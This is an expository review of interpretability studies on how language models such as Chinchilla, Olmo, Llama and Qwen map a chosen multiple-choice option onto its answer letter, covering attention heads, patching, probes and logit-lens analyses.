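A model still has to turn its choice of Mercury into the letter A, whether it knows that Mercury has the shortest year or only recognises it in a list. Most of the evidence on this step comes from two studies. Lieberum and colleagues examined the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and Wiegreffe and colleagues, in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, compared three smaller open models. Both found that a small fraction of the network carries out most of this step, and that attention heads matter more than MLPs in choosing between the letters.

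Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla converts an answer it has already found into a letter, using six MMLU subjects in which it did particularly well. They chose not to study how it finds the answer, so their results don't show where the model stores facts or how it retrieves them.

### The parts that raise the right letter

The analysis of Chinchilla began with direct logit attribution, which calculates each part's own contribution to the right letter's score relative to the mean for the four letters. Averaged over 128 questions, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs, out of 5,200 heads and MLPs in total, supplied 80% of the positive contributions. That figure leaves out parts that consistently lowered the right letter's score, so it is not a share of the final score.

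A part's direct contribution can be misleading, because a later part may cancel it. To check, the researchers took pairs of questions with different right letters and copied the outputs of all 45 parts from the run on the first question into the run on the second. This recovered most of the model's accuracy at giving the first question's right letter, even though the prompt contained the second question.

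Patching the parts one at a time gave messier results. The two with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, and almost all 45 had a negative effect when the right letter was B. The researchers have no satisfying explanation for either result, but they suspect that other parts of the model compensate when one changes.

They then sorted the heads by where they attend from the last token. They multiplied each attention weight by the size of the vector that the head reads there, since a head can attend to a token and copy almost nothing from it. The heads fell into four rough groups:

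- Correct-letter heads attend to the letter of the right option.
- Single-letter heads mostly attend to one particular letter, whether or not it is right.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and seem to strengthen information that is already there.

A single-letter head can't answer questions in general, because it does much the same thing whichever option is right. Most of the 13 MLPs were also specialised. They strongly raised one or two letters when those letters were right, but had little effect on the others or even lowered them. Chinchilla's good scores thus come partly from a general procedure and partly from narrower ones.

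### How a correct-letter head works

The correct-letter heads come closest to a general procedure, and one of them, head 62 in layer 40, made the largest direct contribution of any part. On the planet question, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Earlier heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers, attend from the final bracket to the end of the right option's text, "Mercury", and bring information about it to the bracket.
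2. At the bracket, the correct-letter head computes a query from this information. The query encodes, roughly, "first item in the list".
3. At each letter, the head computes a key that encodes which item the letter labels.
4. The query matches the key at A best, so the head attends mostly to A.
5. The value that the head reads at A encodes the token "A" itself, and the head's output raises the logit of that token.

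The content gatherers are needed because the state at the label A can't reflect the text that follows it. The most important of them, head 18 in layer 24, contributes little directly to the letter but has a large total effect through the correct-letter heads. MLPs in the early and middle layers prepare the values in step 5 by strengthening the information about each letter's identity, and they do this the same way whichever letter is right.

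A head could also find the right letter by elimination. Later labels can hold information about earlier options, so the head could exclude every label after the right answer and select the last one left. If Mars (option C) were right, the head would exclude D and select C from the remaining A, B and C. Lieberum and colleagues think one of Chinchilla's heads may do something like this.

To find out what the queries and keys encode, they collected them from 1,024 questions and split each into its average and its deviation from the average:

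q · k = (q̄ + Δq) · (k̄ + Δk) = q̄ · k̄ + Δq · k̄ + q̄ · Δk + Δq · Δk

The first two terms are the same for every letter, so they can't help the head choose a letter. The third would help if the keys marked the right letter and the query always matched that mark. In practice, only the last term carried much information about the right letter. The head's query must therefore already depend on which option is right, as in step 2.

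Three dimensions captured about 65–80% of the variance in these deviations. When the researchers patched in attention patterns computed from only those three dimensions, they worked as well as the full patterns. The keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query for each right answer pointed towards the matching corner. The queries were more scattered than the keys, perhaps because the model's confidence in the answer was sometimes low.

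The three dimensions encode more than an item's place in the list, because they work less well with other labels. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the patched attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but they were shorter, which weakens the match. Part of what the dimensions encode is therefore general, and part is specific to the usual letters. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly to begin with, and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

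Other changes, such as ending each option with a semicolon instead of a new line, made no difference. The head also can't be relying on a fixed position in the prompt, such as the 110th token, because the patched prompts had different lengths.

A head that finds the right letter on ordinary MMLU questions may therefore do something else when the labels change. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports a related result for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Four of the model's heads concentrate on one label under every set of labels tested, but how strongly they do so depends on the set. Nanda, a co-author of the Chinchilla study, guesses that such features are messy in models of every size.

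The route to the letter also differs between models. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. The heads with the most influence on the answer attended mainly to the line break after an option, not to its letter. The line break follows both the option's letter and its text, so the model's state at that position can already link the two. Sun and colleagues consider these heads closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct-letter heads.

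### Copying a colour

Chinchilla's weights aren't public, and MMLU questions test knowledge as well as the ability to give a letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues designed a task that needs no outside knowledge because the question contains the answer. For example, they tell the model that corn is yellow, then ask it to choose corn's colour from yellow, grey, blue and pink. Every model they tested could write the right colour when the prompt had no options, so any failure on the multiple-choice version must come from the format.

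The task can also show when a model learns the format. The base version of Olmo 7B went from near-chance accuracy on it to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while its scores on harder tests were still poor. The gap between the letters' logits kept growing long after that.

For their main experiments, Wiegreffe and colleagues used Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the colour task, HellaSwag and MMLU. They put each question's options in several orders, so the right option was A in one version and B, C or D in another. They then copied the residual stream at the last token from one version into the other, one layer at a time, using only questions the model got right in both.

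In Olmo, which has 32 layers, copying the state from layer 24 or later made the model give the other version's letter. Copying it from an earlier layer didn't change the answer, although layers 22 and 23 had a small effect on HellaSwag. Patching individual heads showed that a single head accounted for the effect at layer 24.

So by the end of layer 24, the last position contains the information that determines the letter. The model may have chosen an option earlier and stored the choice at other positions, as the two-stage account in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* suggests.

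The logit lens detected the letter at a later stage, with its score rising most at layers 26 and 29. The model therefore seems to need a few layers to convert the information into a form that the unembedding can read. Attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 raised the chosen letter's score above the others, while the MLPs mainly raised all four scores together. In any one layer, only one to four of the 32 heads made a noticeable direct contribution to any letter's score, and some of these heads favoured particular letters. Llama and Qwen showed a similar sequence at different layers.

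### When the options are Q, Z, R and X

Unusual labels changed the sequence in Olmo and Qwen. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the logit lens showed that both models first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. They then switched abruptly to the labels in the prompt, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23 of 28. Patching results for Olmo matched the logit lens, since a state from a prompt with the unusual letters produced the new letter decisively only from layer 29.

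The labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 didn't cause the same detour, probably because numbered lists are common, but layer 29 was important for them too. When Wiegreffe and colleagues patched between a lettered prompt and a numbered one, keeping the right option in the same place, the answer changed from one kind of label to the other at layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the right option's place in the list and layer 29 the label at that place.

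That would fit the partly general "Nth item" feature in Chinchilla, but it is only one possible explanation. If this explanation is right, a researcher who tracks only the logits of Q, Z, R and X will place the model's choice at layer 29, five layers after the model selected a position in the list.

### Different metrics find different parts

Which parts seem important also depends on how researchers measure the output. Take the planet question again, with logits of 5, 4, 2 and 1 for the letters and 8 for "The", and consider three invented parts of a model:

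| What the part adds | Change in A's logit | Change in A's logit relative to the four-letter mean | Change in A's probability over the full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to each of the four letters | +2 | 0 | +19 points |
| 1 to A only | +1 | +0.75 | +7 points |
| 3 to every token in the vocabulary | +3 | 0 | 0 |

Each metric ranks a different part first. The raw logit ranks the third part highest, though that part has no effect on what the model writes. The probability ranks the first part highest, which detects that the answer should be a letter but doesn't help to choose one. Subtracting the mean logit of the letters, as Lieberum and colleagues did, leaves only the second part.

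If they had subtracted the mean over the whole vocabulary instead, the first part would have kept nearly all of its credit, because adding 2 to four tokens out of tens of thousands barely changes that mean. They found several parts like it in early exploration.

Parts that raise the logits of all the letters together have a large effect on what models write. When Wiegreffe and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt, Olmo's last layers raised the logits of all four letters, and the chosen letter took nearly all of the probability. Without the examples, accuracy was similar, but the letters no longer dominated the rest of the vocabulary. A researcher who subtracts the letters' mean logit will miss the part of this change that the letters share. Olmo's layer 31 raised the logits of all tokens, like the third part in the table, so Wiegreffe and colleagues reported both logits and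 probabilities.

The ranking of real patching results can also depend on the metric. Sun and colleagues used questions that can be answered from a longer text but not from a shorter one. They copied one head's output from the run with the longer text into the run with the shorter one, and measured how far the model moved from "cannot be determined" to the right answer. The best head in Qwen3 4B changed the logit difference between these two options by 11.3, and the best head in Llama-3 8B changed it by 4.6. But the right answer's probability rose by only 6 percentage points in Qwen, compared with 41 in Llama. In Qwen, the right answer started 22.8 logits behind "cannot be determined" and was still 11.5 behind after the patch, which leaves it with almost no probability.

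*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes a larger version of the colour task. The paper argues that the metric and the choice of the second prompt each partly define the task under study. It uses the logit difference but concedes that no metric is perfect.

### Does tracing a letter reveal only how models give letters?

In Olmo, largely the same layers produced the letter on the colour task, HellaSwag and MMLU, even though MMLU requires a great deal of knowledge and the colour task requires none. Lieberum and colleagues asked Chinchilla which option matched a given word fragment, such as "concent", and also found largely the same heads and MLPs as on MMLU. A researcher who traces a letter back from the last position on a hard science question will therefore tend to find parts that they would also find on a question that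 requires no knowledge.

A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, provides further support. It compares prompts that put the question before the options with prompts that put it after them. In the second kind, the model reads the options before the question, so it can't mark an option as correct while reading it. Yet in three Llama 3 models, nearly the same heads supplied 80% of the direct contributions for both kinds of prompt, and the top heads ranked in the same order.

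The post concludes that marking the right option can't be the main way these models answer. But it acknowledges that two different methods of choosing could feed the same final heads. If so, a list of those heads can't show which method the model used.

Some of the similarity between easy and hard tests comes from the design of the experiments. As with the planet question, patching between two orders of the same options can only find parts that carry the right option's place or letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues also excluded questions that the model got wrong, where a lack of knowledge would matter most. In the late layers of the base version of Olmo, however, the right letter's lead was smaller and more variable on the harder tests, even when the model answered correctly.

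Overlap between the parts used for two tasks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because unrelated tasks can share many parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models for the heads and MLPs that mattered most to six tasks, including the colour task, two levels of ARC, addition and Boolean logic. With one search method, switching off the parts found for a task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off the parts found for other tasks. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

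The two methods often picked out different parts as important. On a scale where 1 means identical, their results for the same task overlapped by 0.23, whereas the first method's results for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. So if two studies find similar parts for corn and for science questions, the search method may partly explain the similarity.

When Li and Subramani looked at individual neurons inside the MLPs, the results were much more specific to each task. Switching off a task's own neurons reduced performance on that task far more than switching off another task's neurons, and only closely related tasks shared many neurons. The same MLP can therefore do different work on different tasks. That possibility is a weaker objection to the findings about Olmo and Chinchilla, because those findings mostly concern individual attention heads, while many of the parts shared between Li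 and Subramani's tasks were whole MLPs.

Researchers can learn more about why a model chose an option by changing the reasons for the choice instead of the order of the options. Sun and colleagues gave models the same factual question with either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong option, and studied cases in which the passage made the model switch to that option. The options stayed in the same order, so the difference between the runs came from the passage.

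In Llama-3 8B, restoring one head's output from the neutral run raised the right letter's probability by 47 percentage points on average. Restoring only that head's attention weights raised it by 42, so the passage had mostly changed which option the head attended to. The researchers worked back from the letter and traced this change to earlier heads that attended to keywords in the passage, which explained much of the model's mistake.

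Studying the head alone wouldn't have revealed that reason. It also had the largest effect of any head in Llama when the model changed its answer because a longer text had supplied the missing facts. It can therefore pass on a choice based on good evidence or on a misleading argument, and the two cases differ only in the earlier steps.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced an answer letter back towards the model's knowledge. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. An earlier analysis had traced the answer B directly to the letter B in the prompt, but didn't explain why the model had attended to that letter. Their method breaks an attention score into interactions between features, which are patterns in the model's internal states that correspond to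 recognisable concepts.

They found that some attention heads attended to the tokens of option B because a "correct answer" feature was active there. Suppressing that feature at option B and adding it to another option shifted the model's answer, which supports their explanation. The result also suggests that some models mark the right option when the question comes before the options, though they may not when it comes after.

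The "correct answer" feature seemed to depend on two others, one for 1945 as the year the war ended and one for the end of the war in the question. This dependence is much closer to knowledge than a head that copies a letter, although the evidence comes from one easy question. Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace the process further because much of the information arriving from other tokens was in a part of the model's state that their features didn't capture.

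## When does a model settle on an option, and when on its letter?

To answer the planet question, a model has to choose Mercury and produce the letter A, but it can do these at different points. It could choose Mercury at the end of the line "(A) Mercury", at the end of the list, or only at the final bracket, where it produces the letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched states only at the last position, so their experiments could not show whether the model had already chosen an option earlier in the prompt.

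In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt also look at the earlier positions. They conclude that models choose an option soon after reading the list and connect it to a letter only just before answering.

### Reading the choice before the answer

The study tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers) on 2,365 four-option questions from ARC-Easy and 100 questions from the colour-copying task. In the colour questions, the researchers replaced each object's name with "this object", because a model may have learned in training that bananas are yellow.

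They first trained a probe on the model's state at the line break after each option, to predict whether that option was right. The probe did poorly in early layers, improved through the middle ones and stayed accurate to the end. Although they trained it only on ARC-Easy, it also separated right from wrong colours perfectly, from layer 12 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen. The right colour is the only option that already appears in the question, so a probe could pick it out just by detecting repeated words, but such a probe would probably have done badly on ARC-Easy.

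They then trained a probe to predict which of the four options would win from a single state after the list. At the line breaks following the last option, the probe could identify the winner in the middle layers, before the model had reached the word "Answer". At the answer prompt, the probe did poorly until the late layers, where its accuracy rose sharply.

In the training prompts, the first option always had the letter A, the second had B, and so on. A probe that had learned to recognise "first in the list" would therefore score the same as one that had learned to recognise "A". To tell these apart, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, left the option texts where they were, and tested the same probe without retraining it. The planet question might become:

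```
(C) Mercury
(A) Venus
(D) Mars
(B) Neptune
```

The probe will still give the answer it learned for the first option if the state encodes the winner's place, but will give the answer it learned for C if the state encodes the letter. In the middle layers at the end of the list, the probe's answers followed the place, and its accuracy at predicting the new letter fell sharply. In the late layers at the answer prompt, its answers followed the letter instead.

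The late result is almost guaranteed, because the model has to produce the letter at the final bracket. The early result is more informative because it shows that the state at the end of the list can identify the winning option without identifying its letter. Wong and colleagues describe this as a choice in "content space", but their probe could only choose among four positions in the list, so the result doesn't show that the state represents Mercury itself.

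The paper also describes the probe's target inconsistently, sometimes as the right option and sometimes as the option the model will choose. These differ whenever the model is wrong, so it isn't clear which one the early signal follows on those questions.

### Readable early or decided early?

A probe shows only that information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Wong and colleagues ran patching experiments that changed a state along the probe's direction and left the rest alone:

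new state = old state + (clean score − corrupted score) × w

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and a state's score is its component along w. If the clean state scores 3 and the corrupted state scores −1, the patch adds 4w.

The researchers made corrupted prompts in two ways, by swapping the texts of two options or by swapping their letters. If Mercury and Venus swap places, the corrupted prompt begins "(A) Venus (B) Mercury". The researchers can then match the lines of the original and corrupted prompts by letter or by text. Matching by letter gives line A, which now contains Venus, the score it had when it contained Mercury. Matching by text gives Mercury's new line the score that Mercury's old line had. In both cases, they also patched the other swapped option.

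They measured how far each patch restored the logit of the clean prompt's right letter. A faithfulness of 0 means no change from the corrupted run, and 1 means full recovery. They also tried replacing the whole state at the line break instead of one direction:

| Patch | Llama, letters exchanged | Llama, texts exchanged | Qwen, letters exchanged | Qwen, texts exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, matched by letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
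| One direction, matched by text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Whole state, matched by letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Whole state, matched by text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Patching one direction worked when the researchers matched lines by letter and hardly at all when they matched them by text. A direction that marked only whether an option is right would produce nearly the same results, which is a simpler explanation than the researchers' view that the direction is tied to the letter. Mercury is the right answer in both prompts, so its line should have a high score in both. Matching by text replaces that score with another high one, which should do almost nothing. Matching by letter gives Venus the high score and Mercury the low one, which should push the model towards A. The simpler explanation would not account for the −0.28, however.

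Under either explanation, the model seems to use these marks. Changing a single direction at the line breaks recovered most of the right letter's logit in Llama and a bit under half of it in Qwen. But the score was one letter's logit rather than the difference between two, so a patch that raised the logits of all four letters would also have scored well.

The whole-state results suggest that the line break also holds the option's letter. When the two prompts differed only in their letters, copying the states of the matching texts restored the clean letter almost completely in Llama and mostly in Qwen. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that influential heads attend to the line break after an option. Llama's score of 0.18 is harder to explain, because the whole state includes the single direction that scored 0.75 by itself. Wong and colleagues suggest that the transplanted state clashed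 with the text around it.

Whole-state patches can't show which piece of information had the effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on whether models have access to the causes of their own answers, makes the related point that a site in the network can matter to the output whether or not it carries the variable a researcher is interested in.

The signal for the overall winner did much worse than the marks on individual options. Patching the directions used by the four-way probe had a negligible effect at the end of the list and at the word "Answer". The effect rose sharply only at the final bracket, where it sometimes exceeded 1, meaning that the correct letter's logit was higher than in the clean run.

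The winning option is readable early, but the experiments don't establish that the model settles on it early. The model might mark each option separately and compare the marks only at the final bracket, when its attention heads select an option to read. The winner would still be readable at the end of the list, because that position can draw on all four marks, but the model wouldn't need to use that signal.

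Alternatively, the model might decide at the end of the list and store the decision in several places. The patch changed the signal at one position, while the states on the option lines still favoured the other answer, so the patch alone may not have been enough. Erasing the marks on the option lines after the winner becomes readable could separate these possibilities. If the model had already decided, it should still answer correctly without them.

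Wong and colleagues accept that the signals at the end of the list do not control the letter on their own. Similarly, in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that write before answering. They could read a stable preference before the answer appeared, but steering that preference did not reliably change the answer.

### Finding the place, then looking up the letter

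Once a model has settled on an option, it still needs a way to get from that option to a letter. Mueller and colleagues tested the idea that the model first works out the option's place in the list, then looks up the letter at that place. They call the place an "answer pointer". For the planet question, the pointer would be "first" and the lookup would return A.

On an ordinary list, "first" and "A" always go together. To separate them, Mueller and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed in both the right option's place and the letters. For the planet question, such a pair might be:

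| Place | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First | A Mercury | K Neptune |
| Second | B Venus | P Mars |
| Third | C Mars | T Mercury |
| Fourth | D Neptune | W Venus |

A researcher copies part of the model's state from the second prompt into the original one. If that part carries the pointer "third", the model should answer C. If it carries the letter, the model should answer T, which isn't in the original prompt. If it carries neither, the answer should stay A. C would be particularly good evidence for a pointer, because it labels a wrong answer, Mars, in the original prompt and doesn't appear in the second.

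To find the right part of the state, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS). This method trains a set of directions so that copying the state's components along them produces the answer that the hypothesis predicts. They used 16 directions for the pointer and measured how often the prediction came true on new pairs. In the best layer, the success rates were:

| Model and task | Pointer, DAS | Pointer, whole state |
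|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, colours | 93% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, colours | 91% | 68% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, colours | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma-2 2B, ARC-Easy | 88% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 84% | 72% |

In Gemma's middle layers, DAS could isolate the right option's place in the list, first at that option's letter and then at the last token of the prompt. The state at a letter can't reflect the option's text, so the patch there presumably changes the letter's own place in the list, which the pointer has to match.

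These percentages make the evidence look a little stronger than it is, because they average over pairs that differ only in the right option's place, only in the letters, or in both. If only the letters differ, the pointer stays the same, so a patch that does nothing will give the predicted answer. If only the place differs, a patch that carries the letter instead of the pointer will also give the predicted answer. Only the pairs that differ in both rule out both alternatives.

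If the three kinds of pair count equally, a patch could score 67% while failing on every decisive pair. A score of 93% therefore implies success on at least 79% of the decisive pairs, and 84% implies at least 52%. These rates are still good evidence for a pointer, because a patch that carried only the letter would fail on every decisive pair.

*PLOT* (2026), which proposes a faster way to search for such variables, raises a similar objection, that a method that has found nothing can get a high average if most test pairs leave the variable unchanged. *PLOT* retested the pointer in Gemma-2 2B, giving equal weight to pairs that changed the variable and pairs that did not. A patch that did nothing would score about 50%. DAS scored 92% for the pointer and 87% for the letter.

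The paper lists the best layers for one of its five runs, in which DAS found the pointer at layer 17 of 26 and the letter at layer 20. Most of the other methods also placed the pointer at layer 17, and nearly all of them placed the letter between layers 20 and 24. In this model, the last position seems to hold the correct option's place a few layers before it holds the letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggested the same order for layers 24 and 29 of Olmo.

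Both studies trained DAS to find directions that behave like a pointer. Its success shows that such directions exist and that changing them changes the letter, but the model may also choose the letter in other ways. Mueller and colleagues left out every pair in which the model answered either prompt incorrectly, so the pointer account may not hold for wrong answers.

Models seem to use pointers in other tasks too. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) studied questions about stories where the answer is an item such as beer or coffee. Patching the last position at any layer from 34 to 52 redirected the model to a different place in the story, and it answered with the item from that place. The item itself was present at the last position only after layer 56.

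However, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that models don't retrieve linked items by place alone. A model could also find an item by what it is linked to ("the letter beside Mercury"), or by a pointer that comes from the item itself and leads back to it. In the planet example, a patch that carried "the letter beside Mercury" would leave the answer at A. The high scores for the place pointer therefore suggest that models mostly use place on these short lists, but other mechanisms could explain some of the failures.

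### Do models mark the right option?

The pointer account deliberately leaves out how the model works out which place is right. One proposal is that it marks the right option while reading the list. Kamath and colleagues found a "correct answer" feature of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they asked it when the Second World War ended. They had started from a four-step hypothesis:

1. The model copies information about the letter B to the option's text, "1945".
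2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active at "1945".
3. Attention heads at the final bracket look for that feature, attend to "1945" and copy the information about B.
4. This information leads later heads to attend to the letter B itself.

Their analysis of the attention heads supports the third step. The heads generally tended to attend to correct answers, and this tendency was stronger when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. Their steering experiments show that the feature matters, but they don't show exactly where the mark has to be, because the researchers steered every token from the start of one option's text to the start of the next.

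Kamath and colleagues also studied how a model judges whether a stated answer is correct, using yes-or-no questions such as whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted it, and others when it clashed. Changing these heads' inputs from yellow to red was enough to turn the model's "Yes" into "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this.

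The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The model seemed to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart, without first calculating the sum. Kamath and colleagues call this conclusion preliminary and didn't test it on multiple-choice questions. But if models check options in the same way, a model could mark Mercury as right even if it couldn't recall it unprompted.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* that the feature usually still marks the right option when the model gives the wrong letter.

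The main evidence against such marks in the LessWrong post on correct-answer features comes from prompts that put the question after the options. In these prompts, the model can't mark an option as correct while reading it, because it hasn't seen the question yet, but nearly the same heads contribute to the letter. According to the post, marking can also fail when the question comes first. If the question asks which of two hands would win at rock-paper-scissors and the first option is "rock", the model can't tell whether to mark it as correct until it has read the second option.

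The choice of test cases weakens the evidence from the heads. The author used three combinations of model and test in which the model scored at least 90% whether the question or the options came first. One was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on ARC-Easy, which scored 98.6% with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. On another of the post's tests, the same model fell from 80.8% to 44.4% when the options came first, so that combination didn't qualify. The selection therefore excluded cases where the model depended heavily on seeing the question first. In those cases, marking options as it read them would have helped most.

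The author acknowledges several other limits. All the models came from the Llama 3 family. The analysis measured only the heads' direct contributions to the letter, so it could have missed a feature that works through earlier parts of the network. The same heads might serve both methods of choosing. A model might also use the feature when it can and rely on something else when it can't.

The last two possibilities would reconcile the findings. A head at the final bracket can attend to an option marked as right when the question comes first, but when the question comes last, it would have to attend to an option that fits the question, such as the planet closest to the sun. The same head could do both if earlier parts of the network supplied it with different information.

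Wong and colleagues' patching results make this more plausible. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the post's three models, they found that changing the marks at the line breaks strongly affected the letter when the question came first. With the question last, the model must have used other information, yet the post found nearly the same heads. However, the two studies used different questions, and neither patched the marks in prompts that put the options first.

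### Following the letters through the layers

Other researchers have tried to find the layer at which a model chooses by following the letter scores from layer to layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues did this in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026) with the tuned lens, which corrects for the different format of each layer. They tested GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B with four worked examples in each prompt.

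Researchers have described two phases. In roughly the first half of the network, the model moves the permitted answers to the top of its ranking, so that on MMLU the four leading tokens become A, B, C and D. In the remaining layers, the order of these four changes until one ends up first. On MMLU, Pythia's leading letter kept changing, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On a test that asked whether a text was positive or negative, it favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

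To check the first phase without the lens, Gupta and colleagues copied the state at the answer position from a positive-or-negative question into the run on an MMLU question. Pythia still answered with a letter when the state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a later one. This is good evidence about when the model settles which kind of answer to give, but much weaker evidence about when it chooses between A and B, because either letter counted as the same result. They call the second phase "reasoning", but changes in the ranking don't show how the model produces them.

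In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal looked for the layer where the choice between letters settles. From the logit lens's ranking of the letters, they found the layer at which the model's eventual answer rose most. They tested four models on four datasets, with 100 questions from each. On CommonsenseQA, the results were:

| Model | Layer with the largest rise | Average rank of eventual answer at that layer | Mean accuracy before it | Mean accuracy from it onwards | Final accuracy |
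|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 1.01 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 1.52 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.36 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 1.73 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

Qwen's letters settle abruptly. The lens is about as accurate as guessing before layer 25, and close to its final accuracy from then on. The other models settle more gradually. In Granite, the eventual answer had an average rank of 1.73. Since it can be at most three places below first, a different letter was still ahead on at least 24% of questions. Llama's final accuracy was also well above its average accuracy from layer 18 onwards. Removing the later layers to save computation, as the paper suggests, therefore looks risky for these models.

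The layer hardly changed from one dataset to another. Llama and Granite had exceptions only on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, and Qwen and Mistral had none. The layer also stayed the same when the researchers used three or five options. Fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on the datasets changed it in only one case, removing Llama's exception on SuperGPQA.

Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that this is where models commit to an answer. But the stability would also fit if the layer mainly converts a choice into a letter. Converting "first" to "A" is the same task on every test, whereas finding the answer should require different computation for common sense than for graduate physics. If a model had already chosen Mercury but not yet its letter, the rankings of A, B, C and D would look like guesses, as they do before layer 25 in Qwen.

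The results with other labels support this explanation. Aravindan and Kejriwal found that Qwen's final accuracy on another test, QASC, was 77% with Roman numerals and 72% with letters, but its average accuracy from layer 25 onwards was only 57% with numerals and 70% with letters. The model answered at least as well with numerals, but the lens could detect the answer only in later layers. It seems more likely that the model took longer to convert its choice into a numeral than that it took longer to work out the answer.

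A lens can also miss a choice that the model expresses with a different token. Aravindan and Kejriwal note that they didn't count "b" or "second" as equivalent to B. The problem is visible in the results of Gupta and colleagues, who defined the end of the first phase as the point where the top tokens were all permitted answers. In Llama3-8B, one of the top four tokens was sometimes a lowercase letter, and "neutral" appeared beside "positive" where the researchers expected "negative". The lens therefore placed the end of the phase later than the patching experiment did for this model, but the two methods agreed well for the other three.

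The ordinary logit lens is least reliable in the early layers. When Gupta and colleagues applied both lenses to Wikipedia text, the tuned lens mostly ranked very common words highest in early layers, while the logit lens mostly ranked rare tokens highest. They attribute the rare tokens to the logit lens's failure to decode these layers, since a token picked at random from the vocabulary will almost always be rare. A layer where the logit lens ranks the letters no better than chance may therefore contain information about the answer that the lens can't decode.

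Both of these studies applied the lens only to the last position, so they would miss some choices even if the lens were perfectly accurate. In the middle layers, Wong and colleagues could read the winner's place from the state at the end of the list, but the state at the answer prompt still revealed little about it.

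## Can a model represent the right answer and give the wrong letter?

Suppose a model answers the planet question with B, the letter for Venus. It may lack the fact that Mercury has the shortest year. It may have selected Mercury but failed to connect it to the letter A. Or it may be able to make that connection, but something else in the prompt overrides the choice. The letter scores could look the same in all three cases.

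Other tests can help show whether the model can't link options to letters or something in the prompt overrides its choice. If it can't link them, it should also fail on questions that require no knowledge. If something in the prompt overrides its choice, it should answer the same question correctly once researchers remove that part of the prompt.

### Failing to link the option to its letter

The term "symbol binding" comes from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022). In the paper's example, GPT-3 chose A when the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans. It chose A again when the list was reversed, so its answer changed from pizza to French beans.

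To compare models, they put each question's options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and calculated how often a model chose its most common answer, matching answers by text rather than letter. A model that always chose A would score 25%. One that guessed at random would score about 35%, because some option usually comes out ahead by chance. On 100 elementary science questions from OpenBookQA, GPT-2 and a smaller version of InstructGPT scored close to 25%, so the letter or its position must have largely determined their answers. Codex, a model for writing code, and the largest InstructGPT were far more consistent, and GPT-3 was about half as consistent as those two.

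A model that can bind symbols can still get a low score. If it has no preference between the options, even a slight letter bias will decide its answer.

Accuracy gives better evidence, because InstructGPT and Codex both started from GPT-3's weights. OpenAI trained one further on following instructions and the other on code. Robinson and colleagues scored all three models by letter and by option text, with five worked examples in the prompt. The text figures below use whichever of three scoring rules gave the best result:

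| Model | OpenBookQA, by text | OpenBookQA, by letter | RACE-m (reading), by text | RACE-m, by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% | 57.2% | 50.2% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 77.4% | 66.8% | 89.6% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% | 67.0% | 89.2% |

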